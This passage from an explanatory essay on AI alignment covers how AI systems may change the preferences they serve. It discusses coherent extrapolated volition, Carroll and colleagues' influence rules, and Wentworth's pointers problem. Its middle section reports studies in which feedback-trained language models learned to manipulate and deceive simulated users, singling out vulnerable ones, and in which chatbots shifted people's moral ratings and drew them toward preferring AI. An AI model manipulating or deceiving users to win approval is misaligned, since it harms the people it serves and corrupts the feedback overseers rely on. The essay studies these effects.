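CEV is a form of privileged reward in which the chosen set is people's extrapolated volitions. Carroll and colleagues warn that even a machine with the right set might change people in ways that take them further from it. They adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that acted on his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable. An AI that acted on Ben's extrapolated volition could likewise leave the actual Ben in a world he disliked.

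ParetoUD, the most cautious rule, lets the machine act only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, they would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If Ben could come to prefer either the wood or the meadow, the machine couldn't favor either one, but it could probably mend the footpath. In Bob's case it couldn't do anything. Carroll and colleagues concluded that every rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, so designers will have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

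Their model cannot directly represent what Bob wants to happen to his preferences. He can object to a conspiracy video, but not separately to being turned into someone who likes such videos. Ann could ask Ben whether he minded her trying to change his mind, and his answer would count under Christiano's definition, but a machine could also influence that answer.

### Evidence from people and chatbots

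In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick out and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what training can reward, but not how easily real people can be manipulated.

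Later studies tested people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 participants rate how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of the actions with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings didn't change after neutral conversations.

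The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme answers tend to drift the same way when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small, so the study needs repeating. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously arguing with them.

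A chatbot may influence people's priorities even when it hasn't been told to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to give advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Others read a fixed text written by the same AIs. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference was present while people gave their advice but had almost disappeared by the next task. If a machine discusses a decision with Ben and then acts on his answer, even a temporary shift could affect the result.

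People may also come to prefer the machine itself. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

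Some participants may have learned something rather than been manipulated, since after talking to the AI they rated it as more supportive than they had expected. Extrapolation would also have them learn. But the machine still influenced their later choices. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that, in general, repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. A machine that treats each request as new evidence of what Ben wants may partly be measuring its own effect on him.

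In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) therefore argue that designers should aim to govern how AI changes people's preferences, not just satisfy those preferences. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions seem sensible, but designers would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much reflection is enough.

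### The pointers problem

A machine that left Ben's preferences alone would still have to work out what they are about. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he explains that what people value is defined within their own picture of the world. They care about trees, not the light that reaches their eyes, and they want other people to be happy, not just look happy. But some things in their picture may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what a machine should do.

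If the machine adopted Ben's picture of the world, it would make his mistakes when predicting what its actions will do. If it uses a more accurate picture, the things he cares about may not appear in it, so the machine has to translate his concepts into that picture. "Tree" should be fairly easy, since trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognize, but "the old wood" is harder. If the council replaced the oaks one by one with genetically identical saplings, a machine that described forests by their genes might detect no change.

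Asking Ben to rank outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and he gives a low rank to those with visible mass graves. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to go unreported. Watching what Ben does can't fully solve it either, because his choices don't show how much he cares about things they can't affect. If he has emigrated and can do nothing more for the oaks, his behaviour may give no sign that he still wants them to stand.

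A goal of doing whatever Ben wants doesn't have to mention oaks, but the machine must find what in its own model of the world corresponds to Ben's wanting, and then what corresponds to the thing he wants. Suppose he wants the wood to stand because he believes his grandfather's ghost walks there. The machine could try to predict what he would want if he stopped believing in ghosts. He might still want to keep the oaks in memory of his grandfather, or he might no longer care. Either preference would be easier to act on, but it would belong to a Ben without the belief that made him want the wood to stand.
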